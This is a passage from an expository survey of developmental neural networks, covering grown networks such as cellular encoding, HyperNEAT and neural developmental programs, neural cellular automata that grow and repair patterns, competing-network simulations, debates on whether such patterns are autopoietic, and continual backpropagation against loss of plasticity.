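A counter limits how often a cell can return to the top of the tree. If it allows *n* − 2 returns, the tree grows a parity network with *n* inputs and 4*n* − 3 units. Changing only the counter takes the network from 5 units for two inputs to 397 for a hundred. Miikkulainen uses the step from XOR to parity to illustrate how efficiently such instructions can describe structure. *Adding learning to the cellular development process* (1993) describes a genetic algorithm that searches for such grammar trees, which can generate families of networks for parity and symmetry.

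Repetition is also useful for controlling legs. In an earlier simulation, evolution found by itself that a six-legged robot could use six copies of one leg's network, but this took over a million evaluations. Gruau and Quatramaran then used a real eight-legged robot, and each test took a few minutes. They made every genome start with three duplicating divisions, which give 2³ = 8 matching parts, and judged the robot's walking by eye. With these changes, a few hundred evaluations were enough to evolve a controller faster than a hand-programmed one. But they had supplied the number eight, so evolution no longer had to discover the robot's symmetry.

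### Computing connections from positions

Kenneth Stanley, who had developed NEAT with Miikkulainen, looked for a way to get the regular patterns that development produces without simulating growth. In an embryo, the concentration of certain chemicals varies from place to place, and cells develop according to the concentrations around them. Stanley's compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN) takes a position as its input instead of simulating the chemistry. Its units use several kinds of function, such as a bell curve, which can make the two sides of a pattern match, and a sine wave, which can make a pattern repeat.

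HyperNEAT, which Stanley and colleagues published in 2009, uses a CPPN to set the connections of a second, usually much larger network. A designer gives each unit of the larger network a position, and the program calculates every weight from the positions of the two units it connects:

$$w = f(x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2)$$

NEAT evolves the function *f*, which is the CPPN. Suppose *f* is exp(−(*x*₂ − *x*₁)²). Each unit then has a weight of 1 to the unit opposite it in the next layer, 0.37 to that unit's neighbours, and 0.02 to the next units out. This pattern holds along the whole layer, and the genome stays the same length whether the layer has ten units or ten thousand.

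This helps when a task is regular. In checkers, pieces move the same way all over the board, and HyperNEAT learned to evaluate positions faster than NEAT and won more games against new opponents. It also gave simulated four-legged robots well-coordinated gaits. But when Jeff Clune and colleagues made eight or more of a robot's joints faulty, methods that set each weight separately did better.

HyperNEAT has no equivalent of an embryo's intermediate stages. It calculates each weight independently of the others, so no unit can respond to what its neighbours have become. The designer also gives each unit exact coordinates, whereas cells in an embryo have only local chemical signals to indicate their position.

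A recent extension, *Learning Time-Varying Connectomes for Stable Behavior Across Development*, restores part of what HyperNEAT left out by adding the network's age to the CPPN's inputs. Simulated agents, some modelled on young fish, had to follow moving stripes or swim towards a light while their networks gained units. Controllers evolved at only the youngest or only the oldest age usually failed at other ages. Those evolved at just three ages often performed well at the ages in between too, though less consistently when swimming towards the light.

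The researchers decided in advance when and where each unit would appear. The CPPN can calculate the wiring for any age without first calculating the wiring for earlier ages, so no network grows out of a younger one. The experiment shows that one short rule can describe a working network at every age, but not how cells could build those networks by themselves.

### A small network in every cell

In a neural developmental program (NDP), the cells build the network. Every cell holds a state (a list of numbers) and runs a copy of the same small neural networks. Najarro and colleagues describe the following growth step.

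The cells first exchange information about their states with their neighbours, and one small network uses it to update each cell's state. They repeat this as many times as there are links between the two cells that are farthest apart. Each message travels only one link at a time, but by the end information from any cell can have reached every other. A second small network then reads each cell's state and decides whether the cell divides. A new cell connects to its parent and its parent's neighbours, and its state starts as the average of theirs. Finally, a third small network sets the weight between each pair of cells from their states:

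$$w_{ij} = m(s_i, s_j)$$

As in HyperNEAT, one function sets all the weights, but it uses the states that the cells reached during growth instead of positions assigned by a designer. The program can also remove connections whose weights are too small.

In one run, the network grew from a single cell to 2, 4, 5 and then 10 cells in four steps. The program then chose some cells as inputs and others as outputs, replaced each state with a single activation, and tested the network on balancing a pole.

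Najarro and colleagues trained some NDPs by evolution. They trained others with gradients, using a modified growth process that started with the inputs already connected to the outputs. The table gives the main results. For gradient training, it shows the smallest network that reached the best score.

| Task | Training | Numbers in the NDP | Grown network | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | Evolution | 14 | 4 units, 7 connections | Solved |
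| Balancing a pole | Evolution | 162 | 10 units, 33 connections | 500 out of 500 |
| Landing a spacecraft | Evolution | 868 | 16 units, 78 connections | 116 (200 counts as solved) |
| Balancing a pole | Gradient | 11,223 | 31 units | 500 out of 500 |
| Landing a spacecraft | Gradient | 11,445 | 37 units | 130 |
| Recognising small images of digits | Gradient | 13,739 | 98 units | 93% correct |
| Making a robot run | Gradient | 11,889 | 56 units | 29 (43.1 for an ordinary network) |

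These are simple tasks, and the NDPs did not solve all of them. Growing the network for longer didn't always help. In the landing task, the score fell from 130 after 48 growth steps to 110 after 128. An NDP cannot detect when its network is large enough.

### Why the cells became too alike

All the cells in an NDP run the same program, so they behave differently only if their states differ. In *Growing Artificial Neural Networks for Control*, Nisioti, Plantec and colleagues (2024) found that the states tended to become identical within the first few growth steps. The cells then all made the same decisions, and the weights either became enormous or shrank almost to zero. Embryos face a similar problem, since a few nearly identical cells must produce thousands of types of neuron.

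Nisioti and colleagues tried two remedies. They gave each starting cell a unique, permanent label that its descendants inherit, so the network always contains several distinct lineages. They also added lateral inhibition, which biologists think helps keep cells different in embryos. When a cell changes its state, divides or updates a connection, it prevents its neighbours from doing the same for two growth steps. Neighbouring cells therefore act at different times and in different circumstances.

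They tested NDPs with labels on four simulated tasks: reaching for a target, balancing a double pendulum, running with a two-legged robot, and running with a four-legged robot. The NDPs eventually solved all four, but without labels they didn't improve on any. The researchers reported how lateral inhibition affected the cells' variety but gave no separate task scores for it. In the reaching task, the cells stayed different with inhibition and became identical almost at once without it. The evidence that variety improves control therefore comes from the labels, which the designers supplied before growth began.

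Nisioti and colleagues also compared the NDP with a method that calculates all the weights in a single step from a unique label for each unit. They found no statistically significant difference on any task, though with only three training runs per method they could have missed a modest one. The results provide no evidence that gradual growth helped. Evolving the weights directly was much faster on the two running tasks.

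### Growth that also removes cells

NDPs add cells but never remove them. In a developmental graph cellular automaton (DGCA), each node of a network can divide, stay as it is or disappear. The nodes in *A Model of Cell Division and Differentiation with Developmental Graph Cellular Automata*, by Waldegrave, Stepney and Trefzer, have three possible states. At every step, each node counts its incoming and outgoing neighbours in each state. A small network uses these counts and the node's own state to select the node's action and, if the node divides, determines which neighbours the new node connects to. The nodes then count again, and another small network sets their new states. The whole growth rule consists of 180 numbers.

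When nodes disappear, the graph can break into separate pieces. The researchers compare these pieces to biological cells, because each continues to develop by the same rule but may end up with a different structure. One evolved rule produced pieces with 292 and 114 nodes and very different wiring. Another produced one piece resembling the gene network of the bacterium *E. coli* and one resembling the nervous system of the roundworm *C. elegans*. The resemblance is only in how often various patterns of links among three nodes occur, and neither piece had to do anything that the bacterium's genes or the worm's neurons do.

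Barandiaran and Stovold (2025), in *Growing Reservoirs with Developmental Graph Cellular Automata*, used the grown graphs as reservoirs, which are recurrent networks whose connections stay fixed while training adjusts only the part that reads out the answer. The reservoirs had to reproduce a sequence in which each value depended on the previous ten. Grown reservoirs with at most 100 nodes did better than random ones with 200. But the grown reservoirs were the best from 1,000 rounds of selection, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of growth from that of selection.

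Other recent systems copy embryos more closely. In *MorphoNAS* (2025), simulated chemicals spread between cells and influence how they develop, and axons grow towards higher concentrations. *Structure as Computation* (2026) starts from one stem cell and uses fixed rules based on gene activity in the mouse cortex to produce 5,000 cells, of which only 85 become mature neurons.

Lifelike growth rules don't usually produce a useful network without selection. In *Activity-Dependent Plasticity in Morphogenetically-Grown Recurrent Networks*, Medvid, Valenia and Glybovets (2026) grew 50,000 MorphoNAS networks, each from a random genome of 54 numbers. On a pole-balancing test, 95.3 per cent of the networks scored below 200 out of 500, and only 769, or about 1.5 per cent, scored 475 or more.

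### Does growth do more than save space?

Growth may be just a way of storing a large network in a small genome. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) takes roughly this view, presenting developmental encodings as a way to keep a network's description short. *L-System Genetic Encoding for Scalable Neural Network Evolution* (2026) considers one such encoding, the L-system, a set of rules that repeatedly replace each symbol with a group of symbols. It shows that for some networks, adding a fixed number of symbols to the rules doubles the number of units, so ten such additions take a network from a thousand units to about a million.

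However, only regular networks can be described this briefly. Ten units can be connected in 2¹⁰⁰ different ways, counting links in both directions and from a unit to itself. A 20-bit genome can specify only about a million of these, so no growth rule can give most networks a short description.

The NDPs of 2023 didn't save space. The program that grew the pole-balancing network contained 162 numbers, while the network had 33 weights. Najarro and colleagues expect that longer growth could produce networks larger than the program. In their gradient-trained versions, scores rose with network size at first, but on pole balancing and landing they stopped rising before the networks reached 40 units.

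They also suggest that growth can be essential because the only way to find out what some simple growth rules produce is to follow every step. That may be true of an NDP as well, but it doesn't make the resulting network any better than the same network obtained another way.

Growth can change how evolution searches. In Gruau's robots, a single mutation could alter the network of every leg at once, so the same improvement didn't have to evolve six times. After growth ends, however, the network works exactly like one with the same connections specified by hand. The 2023 version of the NDP grows its network without using anything the agent senses or does, so nothing in the network reflects the agent's own experience.

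Plantec, Pedersen and colleagues (*Evolving Self-Assembling Neural Networks*, 2024) extended the NDP so that an agent's connections can form and disappear while it acts, depending on its activity and rewards. In one task, the agent searched for food at either end of a row of five squares, and the food sometimes switched ends. New connections formed to the output that moved the agent towards the current food, while connections to the opposite output disappeared. When the researchers froze the network before the task began, the agent couldn't adapt.

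The extended NDP also went through a developmental phase before it had any experience of the task, in which simulated random activity in its sensors helped to shape its connections. This activity was similar to the spontaneous activity in an embryo's brain. Agents that went through this phase balanced a pole better on their first attempt than those that did not.

The food experiment is the best evidence here that growth can do more than carry out the genome's instructions, since the connections depended on where the food was, which the genome couldn't specify. But changing the weights of existing connections can also store such information. In the food task, agents that could change only their weights reached similar top scores, though their average was lower. On pole balancing, these agents failed, while agents that could also add and remove connections succeeded.

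### After growth ends

In most of these systems, the program freezes the network once growth ends. Cellular encoding removes the reading heads, and the original NDP stops using the cells' states. The units then only calculate activations.

Medvid and colleagues tested what happens if learning continues after growth. While a network was balancing a pole, they changed each of its weights by

$$\Delta w_{ij} = \eta\, x_i x_j - \lambda\, w_{ij}$$

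where *x* is a unit's activation, *η* sets the direction and speed of learning, and *λ* makes weights decay. Networks that already scored between 350 and 450 gained about 61 points on average with the best settings for each network. The poorest networks gained about two. A single setting for all networks in the better group lost 86 per cent of the possible gain. For most of the fairly good networks, it worked better to weaken connections between units that were active together than to strengthen them. The same was true of random networks, so this preference doesn't come from growth.

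Such learning improves a network's performance, but no part of the network needs it to keep existing, whereas a living neuron needs upkeep to survive. Plantec and colleagues' networks can replace connections throughout an agent's life, but most changes happened in a short early period, and the number of units never changed.

DGCAs come closer to continual self-production, the first of the six features. Some never settle into a fixed graph but repeat a cycle in which nodes divide and disappear, and the same arrangement returns with some of its nodes replaced. Sometimes the graph also splits off a copy of the single node it grew from. The cycle has the outward pattern that Jonas saw in organisms, whose form persists while their material changes. But the nodes don't make the rule they follow or the memory they occupy. The cycle is also predetermined and nothing outside affects it, so it would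 repeat forever without the graph doing anything to protect it.

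## Neural cellular automata: growth, repair and competition for space

Some researchers use neural cellular automata to study how living tissue might grow and repair itself. A neural cellular automaton (NCA) is a grid of cells that all update their state with the same small trained network, each using only information from its neighbours. In *Growing Neural Cellular Automata*, Mordvintsev, Randazzo and colleagues (2020) trained NCAs to grow a small picture from a single cell. Visitors to the article's web page can erase part of the picture and watch the remaining cells fill it in.

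A cell in an NCA is one square of the grid and holds a list of numbers. The number of units in the small network never changes, so only the pattern on the grid grows and heals.

### How one update works

Each cell holds 16 numbers, called channels. Three give its red, green and blue colour. The fourth, alpha, gives its opacity and determines whether the cell counts as alive. The other 12 have no preset meaning, and the network can learn to use them for memory or for signals between cells.

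An update has four steps:

1. The program measures each cell's surroundings. It takes the cell's own 16 numbers and estimates how steeply each channel rises from left to right and from top to bottom across the three-by-three block around the cell. For the first estimate, it adds up the three values on the right, counting the middle one twice, and subtracts the same sum for the left. If alpha is 1 all along the right and 0 all along the left, the result is 4. This gives 48 numbers per cell.
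2. The small network, which has 128 hidden units and about 8,000 weights and biases, turns the 48 numbers into a change for each of the 16 channels.
3. Each cell applies its change with a probability of one half and otherwise stays as it is. Living tissue has no clock that makes all its cells act at once, and the random timing imitates this.
4. The program checks which cells are alive. A cell counts as alive if alpha is above 0.1 in the cell itself or in any of its eight neighbours. The program sets every channel of all other cells to zero.

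Zuo, Shi and Liu (2026), in *Where Does Randomness Matter in Neural Cellular Automata?*, write the whole update as

$$y_t = x_t + M_t \odot f(K * x_t), \qquad x_{t+1} = g(x_t) \odot g(y_t) \odot y_t$$

where *x* is the state of the grid, *K* ∗ *x* the measurements from step 1, and *f* the small network. *M* is 1 for cells that apply their change and 0 for those that skip it. *g* is 1 for living cells and 0 for dead ones, and the program checks it both before and after the change.

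The pattern starts from one seed cell with an alpha of 1, so at first only the seed and its eight neighbours count as alive. Once a neighbour's alpha rises above 0.1, the cells next to it count as alive too, so the living area can spread by at most one cell per update. In *Structured Fluctuations and the Information Dynamics of Self-Maintenance*, Masumori, Sato and Ikegami (2026) grew a lizard-shaped pattern of about 500 living cells in roughly 50 updates. If alpha falls to 0.1 or less everywhere, the whole grid becomes zero and stays zero.

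To train the network, the program runs the grid for 64 to 96 updates, then compares the colour and alpha channels with a target picture. The loss is the average squared difference, which the program backpropagates through all the updates.

In experiments by Zuo and colleagues, random timing made training more reliable, but NCAs could learn and hold a picture without it. At one learning rate, all ten NCAs trained with random timing learned their picture, compared with three of the ten that updated every cell every time. Six of the seven failures ended as an empty grid. Four NCAs trained without randomness at lower learning rates also succeeded. The ten trained with random timing still held their picture for 4,096 updates when the researchers switched the randomness off.

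### Repair depends on training

Mordvintsev and colleagues used three training regimes, which differ in the grid's starting state. In the first, *grow*, every run starts from the seed. Training therefore doesn't cover anything after the 96th update, and many of the pictures later decay or spread out of control.

In the second regime, *persist*, the program keeps a pool of 1,024 grids from earlier runs and starts new runs from them, so the rule must also keep a finished picture intact. In each batch, the program replaces the worst grid with a fresh seed so that training still includes growth from a seed. The third regime, *regenerate*, works like *persist*, except that the program also erases a circle from some of the grids before each run.

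Zuo and colleagues trained ten NCAs in each regime, half on a picture of a flower and half on one of a heart. All 30 reproduced their picture accurately after 96 updates, but they behaved differently after that. The last two columns show how much of the error caused by damage disappeared within 80 updates. A negative figure means the error grew.

| Regime | Picture still intact after 4,096 updates | Damage repaired, flower | Damage repaired, heart |
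|---|---|---|---|
| Grow | 2 of 10 | −46% | −46% |
| Persist | 10 of 10 | −7% | 4% |
| Regenerate | 10 of 10 | 85% | 99% |

The *persist* NCAs had a more limited kind of stability, in which small disturbances faded. When the researchers added a tiny random disturbance to a finished flower, the disturbance shrank at a rate that would leave about a fifth of it after 64 updates. In the *grow* NCAs, the disturbance grew at a rate that would nearly triple it over the same number of updates. An NCA can therefore correct small errors everywhere in the pattern but still fail to fill a hole.

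Some repair is possible even without damage in training. Mordvintsev and colleagues observed that *persist* NCAs often develop some ability to regenerate. *Growing 3D Artefacts and Functional Machines with Neural Cellular Automata* (2021) describes a caterpillar-like machine made of blocks. After the researchers cut it in half, it regrew 99 per cent of its blocks if its training had included damage and 30 per cent if not. Without such training, a tree regrew more successfully than the caterpillar. According to *Texture Regenerating and Grafting Using Genome-Driven Neural Cellular Automata* (2026), an NCA that produces a single texture can learn repair with only the pool, but one that produces several textures also needs damage in training. The cells around a hole in a texture probably have all the information they need to fill it, because a texture looks much the same everywhere, whereas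 a caterpillar needs particular parts in particular places.

Masumori and colleagues offer an explanation that fits these results. Learning to keep a picture stable makes it an attractor, a state to which the grid returns after some disturbances. Training with damage widens the range of disturbances from which it can return. On this view, training for stability alone produces some repair, but the grid reliably repairs large wounds only if it has also been trained with damage.

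### Several networks on one grid

An ordinary NCA has no other networks to compete with. *Petri Dish NCA*, a 2025 project by Zhang, Risi and Darlow from the company Sakana AI, puts up to 15 networks on one 256 by 256 grid. Each network has up to about 500,000 weights of its own and calculates changes only for the cells it holds and their immediate neighbours.

When several networks calculate a change for the same cell, the program compares their strength. Each proposed change includes a list of attack numbers, *a*, and a list of defence numbers, *d*. The strength *s* of network *i* and its share *w* of the cell are

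$$s_i = \sum_{j \neq i} \cos(a_i, d_j), \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

The cosine is 1 if two lists point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions. An attack is therefore strongest when it matches a rival's defence, so a defence works by differing from the attacks it meets. A fixed background also counts as a rival. The cell's new state combines all the proposed changes in proportion to *w*.

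Suppose three networks have strengths of 1.0, 0.8 and −0.5 in some cell, ignoring the background. Their shares are 49, 40.1 and 10.9 per cent. A network loses the cell if its share is below a threshold, set at 40 per cent, so the third network drops out and its share goes to the others. At most two networks can hold a cell at once.

Each network learns by gradient descent to hold as much of the grid as possible. Its loss is

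$$L_i = -\log \sum_{x,y} A_i(x,y)$$

where *A* is the network's share of the cell at position (*x*, *y*). Because of the logarithm, doubling a small territory lowers the loss as much as doubling a large one. Ordinary NCAs finish training before anyone uses them, but these networks keep learning for as long as the simulation runs, so each one's rivals keep changing.

Zhang and colleagues observed spiral waves when three networks competed. They also saw territories repeatedly grow and shrink. In one simulation, the networks formed pairs whose territories fitted together, which they interpret as a sign of symbiosis. They call these experiments exploratory and illustrate them mainly with selected frames and videos. Sakana AI's *Petri Dish NCA* page suggests that some networks beat others of identical design because they store more information on the grid, but the group was still looking for a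 way to measure this.

The shares in each cell add up to 100 per cent, so a network can gain share only if another loses it. This resembles the competition among young neurons for a survival factor. However, a network expands because its designers wrote a loss function that rewards expansion, whereas a neuron needs the factor to survive. The competitors are also entire networks, and a losing network keeps all its units.

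### Keeping the competition going

Darlow, one of the three researchers, developed a later version, *Digital Ecosystems* (2026), which runs in a web browser. Users can change more than 40 settings, draw walls and erase territory while the networks, called species, continue to learn.

The species no longer learn only to expand. They share one loss,

$$L = \frac{1}{k}\log\sum_i e^{-k g_i} \;-\; w_d\,\frac{H(p)}{\log N}$$

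where *g* measures the size of a species, *H*(*p*) how evenly the grid is divided, and *N* the number of species. With *k* set to 8, the first term depends mostly on the smallest species, so learning mainly helps the one that is doing worst. The second term rewards an even division. Small species also get a bonus in the competition for cells. If there are five species and one of them has only 5 per cent of the population, the program adds 0.6 to its strength, which normally multiplies its odds of holding a cell by about 1.8.

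If a species' shares across the whole grid add up to less than one cell, the program respawns it by placing five new seed cells at random positions. The original Petri Dish NCA let species die out permanently.

In one experiment, Darlow erased part of a wall, and the nearest species spread quickly through the gap. The balancing loss then slowed it down, and the others pushed back. In another, Darlow lowered the threshold for holding a cell, and species that had held separate territories began to share cells in a checkerboard pattern. A simulation that started at the lower threshold developed similar sharing.

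The learning algorithm also made a large difference. Plain gradient descent produced steady territories, while with Adam, a common variant, at a high learning rate, one species briefly took about three quarters of the grid and then collapsed. Most of these results come from single runs, and Darlow presents them as observations to follow up.

Because the loss directly rewards an even division, some of the stabilising effect of learning that Sakana AI's *Digital Ecosystems* announcement describes as unexpected is unsurprising. A species also loses little when it dies out on the grid, because the program can bring it back with five cells. Darlow acknowledges that the species coexist under "an immigration floor" and that only switching off this respawn would show whether they could coexist unaided.

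In *Evolving Many Worlds*, Berdica, Foerster and colleagues (2026) used selection to try to keep the competition interesting. They found that Petri Dish NCAs often collapse. Some freeze into a fixed pattern, some turn into noise, and in others a single network takes over the grid. Once one way of interacting dominates, gradient learning tends to reinforce it.

They therefore ran 30 grids, called worlds, in parallel for 500 rounds. Every five rounds, the program replaced the lowest-scoring worlds, about a quarter of the total, with altered copies of high-scoring ones. Each copy kept its parent's half-developed grid and trained networks, with small random changes to the weights and sometimes to settings such as the learning rate. Half the score measured how much a world's changes in territory differed from those of earlier worlds. The other half measured how different the world looked from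 the other current worlds, using an image-recognition network.

With the original fixed settings, a world of three networks ended in noise. Random settings produced some regular cycles. The selected worlds produced more varied patterns, including clusters that sent out small groups of cells that settled elsewhere. In worlds with three, five and seven networks, the average score fell at first, then rose through the remaining rounds. Selection rewarded that same score, so the rise shows that the method achieved its aim, but not that the patterns became more lifelike.

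Berdica and colleagues also took two measurements that selection didn't directly reward. In worlds with seven networks, several species were present in practically every frame, and their diversity averaged 82 per cent of the maximum. The other measurement was effective complexity,

$$C = H\,(1 - R)$$

where *H* is how varied the grid is, on a scale from 0 to 1, and *R* is the size of a compressed copy of the grid relative to the original. A blank grid has an *H* of zero, and noise can't be compressed, so *C* is close to zero for both. The selected worlds averaged 0.21. This supports the claim that they avoided collapse, but the researchers compare the figure with the theoretical zero and show the worlds with fixed and random settings mainly in pictures. How much selection improved on those settings is therefore less clear.

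### Plants that need nutrients

In all these systems, a cell can stay alive indefinitely without consuming anything. *Biomaker CA* (Randazzo and Mordvintsev, 2023), by two of the researchers behind the original growing NCA, requires cells to consume resources to stay alive. It simulates a cross-section of soil and air in which plants grow from two-cell seeds.

Every plant cell needs two nutrients. Roots absorb one from the earth next to them, and leaves absorb the other from the air. Cells can pass nutrients to their neighbours but can't take any from them. At every step, each cell loses a fixed amount of both nutrients, and a cell that runs out of either dies. For example, a leaf that has three units of earth nutrient and loses one per step will die after three steps unless a neighbour passes it more, however much air nutrient it absorbs. A plant therefore has to transport nutrients through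 its whole body.

When a cell dies, it becomes earth if it still holds earth nutrient, air if it holds only air nutrient, and empty space if it holds neither. Growing roots destroy earth, and only dying cells create more of it, so plants gradually change the ground they grow in.

A cell uses nutrients to produce a new cell and gives it part of what remains. It also uses nutrients to become a root, leaf or flower. A flower with enough nutrients can produce a seed that inherits the parent's parameters with small random changes. Cells past half their maximum age lose extra nutrients at every step, so no plant can live forever.

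Randazzo and Mordvintsev tested two plant designs and two mutation methods in four environments, with 16 runs of each combination. The table gives the range across the four combinations of design and method.

| Environment | Conditions | Runs in which all plants died within 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Slow ageing, low upkeep | 0% |
| Collaboration | Almost no ageing, high upkeep | 0–6% |
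| Sideways | Nutrients come from only two corners | 0% |
| Pestilence | Maximum age of 300 steps, costly specialisation | 44–69% |

A thousand steps was too short a test for the sideways environment, where all the plants died within 10,000 steps in 19 to 81 per cent of runs. In one longer run, the dead plants left a huge heap of earth on which it was hard to survive.

Evolution in the simulation made the plants hardier. The researchers took the parameters of 16 plants that were still alive after 6,200 steps of a run in the pestilence environment and started a new run with each. All the plants died in one of these 16 runs, compared with seven of 16 for the original design. The survivors were not selected with a fitness function; they only had to reproduce. All 16 came from one successful run, so other runs might have produced less hardy plants.

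Biomaker comes closer than the earlier systems to the fourth of the six features, a standard of survival that no designer chose. A NEAT network disappears because it scored badly, whereas a Biomaker plant disappears because its cells ran out of nutrients or failed to produce seeds in time. Biomaker's designers still had a large part in what survives. They set the maximum age and how many nutrients cells need for upkeep, although animals don't choose how much energy their bodies need either. They also wrote the first plants by hand, because plants with random parameters almost never survive.

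The resemblance to metabolism is weaker. In a living cell, food supplies both the energy and the material for the cell's parts. In Biomaker, a nutrient is a number that the program subtracts from, and a well-fed leaf has the same parts as a starving one. The parameters that control a plant's growth are stored in a separate table and need no nutrients. The size of that table does depend on a real resource, the computer's memory. If it has room for 64 sets of parameters and 64 plants are alive, no flower can produce a new kind of plant until one of them dies out.

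### Does a self-repairing pattern maintain itself?

Some researchers say these patterns maintain themselves much as organisms do. Berdica and colleagues call theirs "strikingly autopoietic", although they show that the structures persist, not that they produce their own parts. Masumori and colleagues make a more detailed case, describing the growing NCA as "precarious self-maintenance", in which an organised system lasts only as long as its own processes keep running.

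Their evidence is that the channels continue to fluctuate after the picture is complete. They fluctuate even if every cell applies every change, so the random timing isn't the cause. Most cells hardly vary, while a few fluctuate about a hundred times as strongly. In one experiment, the researchers damaged the lizard and then blocked small changes in the cells farthest from the wound. The repair was significantly worse, although about 74 per cent of the living cells could still change freely.

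This is good evidence that repair depends on activity across most of the pattern, but weaker evidence that the pattern needs this activity in order to persist. In the standard NCA, about half the cells skip each update, and a skipped cell whose alpha is above 0.1 keeps the same values. A biological cell that stopped working while its neighbours carried on would begin to break down. Cells on the grid don't decay in this way, so only outside damage and the update rule itself can disrupt a finished picture. The update rule slowly deforms most pictures trained in the *grow* regime.

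A more basic objection, which also applies to DGCAs, is that the pattern restores its colours but doesn't produce the grid, the update rule or the computer's memory. A grid of 72 by 72 cells with 16 channels consists of 82,944 numbers. The memory chip stores all of them whether the lizard is healthy or dead, and the lizard plays no part in storing them.

One reply is that organisms also rely on a physics they didn't make. A bacterium produces its own membrane, but it doesn't produce space, electric charge or the laws of chemistry. The biologist and computer scientist Randall Beer has developed this idea with the Game of Life, a cellular automaton whose cells are either on or off. A cell that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and a cell that is off turns on if exactly three are. Some patterns, called gliders, move diagonally across the grid and recover their shape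 in a different set of cells every four steps.

Beer et al. (2024) treat the update rule as "a kind of physics" that supports a kind of chemistry. A glider is then a closed network of processes, each of which helps to bring about the others. Such networks satisfy one interpretation of self-production (*An Investigation into the Origin of Autopoiesis*), but only if "boundary" is defined broadly. A glider has nothing like a cell wall (*Simulated Autopoiesis in Liquid Automata*, 2024). Its boundary is the set of surrounding cells that must each be in a particular state, on or off, for it to survive.

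The reply works better for gliders than for the growing NCA. The Game of Life's rule contains nothing specific to gliders and supports many other patterns. An NCA's rule is trained on one particular picture, and its 8,000 parameters contain whatever is needed to produce it, which makes them more like a genome than like laws of physics. Mordvintsev and colleagues' own account suggests the same comparison. *Open Ended Dreamer* (Glanois, Sudhakaran and colleagues, 2023), which reuses their text, describes an imagined version built from tiny computers, one for each cell. Each computer would hold the network's weights and code, the "cell genome", in about ten kilobytes of read-only memory. Unlike a salamander's cells, which copy and repair their genome, these cells could not even alter theirs.

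Biomaker separates the two more clearly. All its plants live under the same rules for gravity, nutrients and ageing, which can fairly count as physics. Each kind of plant has its own parameters, which it passes on with changes. A plant also uses nutrients to produce its own cells, but it doesn't make or repair its parameters, so the reply applies to the plant's environment but not to everything inside the plant.

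A glider from Lenia, a family of cellular automata with smoothly varying states, makes the idea of a computer's own physics more plausible. *Non-Platonic Autopoiesis of a Cellular Automaton Glider in Asymptotic Lenia* (2024) reports that this glider keeps its form when the program calculates in fairly coarse steps but falls apart when the steps in space or time are much finer, even though finer steps should approximate the underlying equations better. The equations alone don't sustain the glider, so it can't be just a simulation of something that exists in them. It is a real pattern in the running program, but its survival also depends on the step sizes someone chose.

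Even if update rules count as physics, a bacterium takes in molecules and builds them into its membrane, whereas patterns like the lizard never acquire memory or build any part of the computer they run on. They only change the values stored there. Beer's approach treats those values as the material of a small artificial world, in which case the pattern does produce its own material. A functionalist can accept this because the organisation is the same, but Seth can't, because his argument requires an activity that can't be separated from its material. The lizard's repair can be separated from the computer, since anyone could copy the 82,944 numbers and the update rule to another machine halfway through, and the lizard would finish healing there.

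## Units removed or reset during learning

Engineers also remove or reset units in ordinary networks during gradient training. A program scores every unit, then deletes the lowest-scoring ones or gives them new random weights. They usually do this to make the network smaller or to keep it able to learn.

### How a network stops learning

A network that keeps training on new tasks can gradually become worse at learning them, a problem researchers call loss of plasticity. It differs from forgetting, in which a network gets worse at tasks it learned earlier.

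*Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated the problem with a long series of picture tasks. In each task, a network learned to tell apart a different pair of object types, such as cats and houses. The tasks did not get harder, so a network that could still learn should have kept scoring about as well. The networks classified up to 88 per cent of the test pictures correctly on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task their accuracy had fallen to about that of a linear network, which can only add up weighted inputs.

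A simulated ant-like robot had the same problem even though nothing in its surroundings changed. It learned to walk with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, and improved for about 3 million time steps. Its performance then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed in every trial. Most experiments of this kind stop after about 3 million steps, before the collapse would appear.

Dohare and colleagues found that as networks lost plasticity, their weights grew, their units became more alike, and more units fell silent. A unit that turns negative sums into zero falls silent when its sum is negative for every example. The gradient for its incoming weights is then also zero, so training no longer changes them. Researchers call such a unit dead, although it stays in the network. In a series of 800 tasks with scrambled pictures of digits, up to a quarter of the units died in this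 way.

### Replacing the least useful units

Continual backpropagation, which Dohare and colleagues first described in 2021, adds one operation to ordinary training. From time to time, it gives the least useful unit in a layer a fresh start. The program measures usefulness with a running score, the contribution utility:

$$u_i \leftarrow \gamma\,u_i + (1-\gamma)\,|a_i|\sum_k |W_{ik}|$$

Here *a*ᵢ is the unit's activation, *W*ᵢₖ is its weight to unit *k* in the next layer, and *γ* is 0.99. A unit therefore has a high utility if it is strongly active and has large outgoing weights. For example, a unit with a utility of 0.30, an activation of 0.5, and outgoing weights of 0.2, −0.4 and 0.1 has a current contribution of 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35, so its utility rises slightly, to 0.3005. If its activation then stays at zero, its utility falls by 1 per cent at each step, to about 37 per cent of that value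 after 100 steps.

Two settings control the replacements. The replacement rate is the fraction of units that the program replaces per step. One layer in the experiments had 512 units and a rate of 0.00001, so the program replaced one unit about every 200 steps. When a replacement is due, the program picks the unit with the lowest utility, draws new random incoming weights for it, and sets its outgoing weights to zero. The new unit therefore doesn't disturb what the network already does, but its utility is also zero, so it would normally be replaced next. To prevent this, the maturity threshold protects every new unit for a set number of steps, such as 1,000. *CBPNet* (2025), which adapts the algorithm for small devices, calls this a "grace period".

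Continual backpropagation did best on the picture tasks and was still learning well after 5,000 of them. On the last task, a network trained this way needed ten passes through the pictures to reach its best accuracy, while one restarted from random weights needed about 125. In another experiment, a network learned to recognise five kinds of object, then ten, and so on up to 100. Standard training left it 5 per cent less accurate than a network retrained from scratch on all 100. Continual backpropagation closed this gap and left almost no units dead. The robot also kept most of its ability to learn, although here the researchers had to add a small penalty for large weights because the results were otherwise too sensitive to the settings.

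Dohare and colleagues conclude that lasting learning needs a random component in addition to gradients, but their results don't fully support this. A penalty for large weights, without randomness or unit replacement, also let the network keep improving over 5,000 picture tasks. The penalty worked less well on the scrambled digits, where units kept dying. The experiments are good evidence that replacing units works, but they don't show as clearly that it is necessary.

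The paper describes the utility score as a rule of thumb that considers only current data. A unit that was essential for an earlier task can get a low score when the current data doesn't include that task, and the program may then erase it. The algorithm therefore does nothing to prevent forgetting.

### What later work has added

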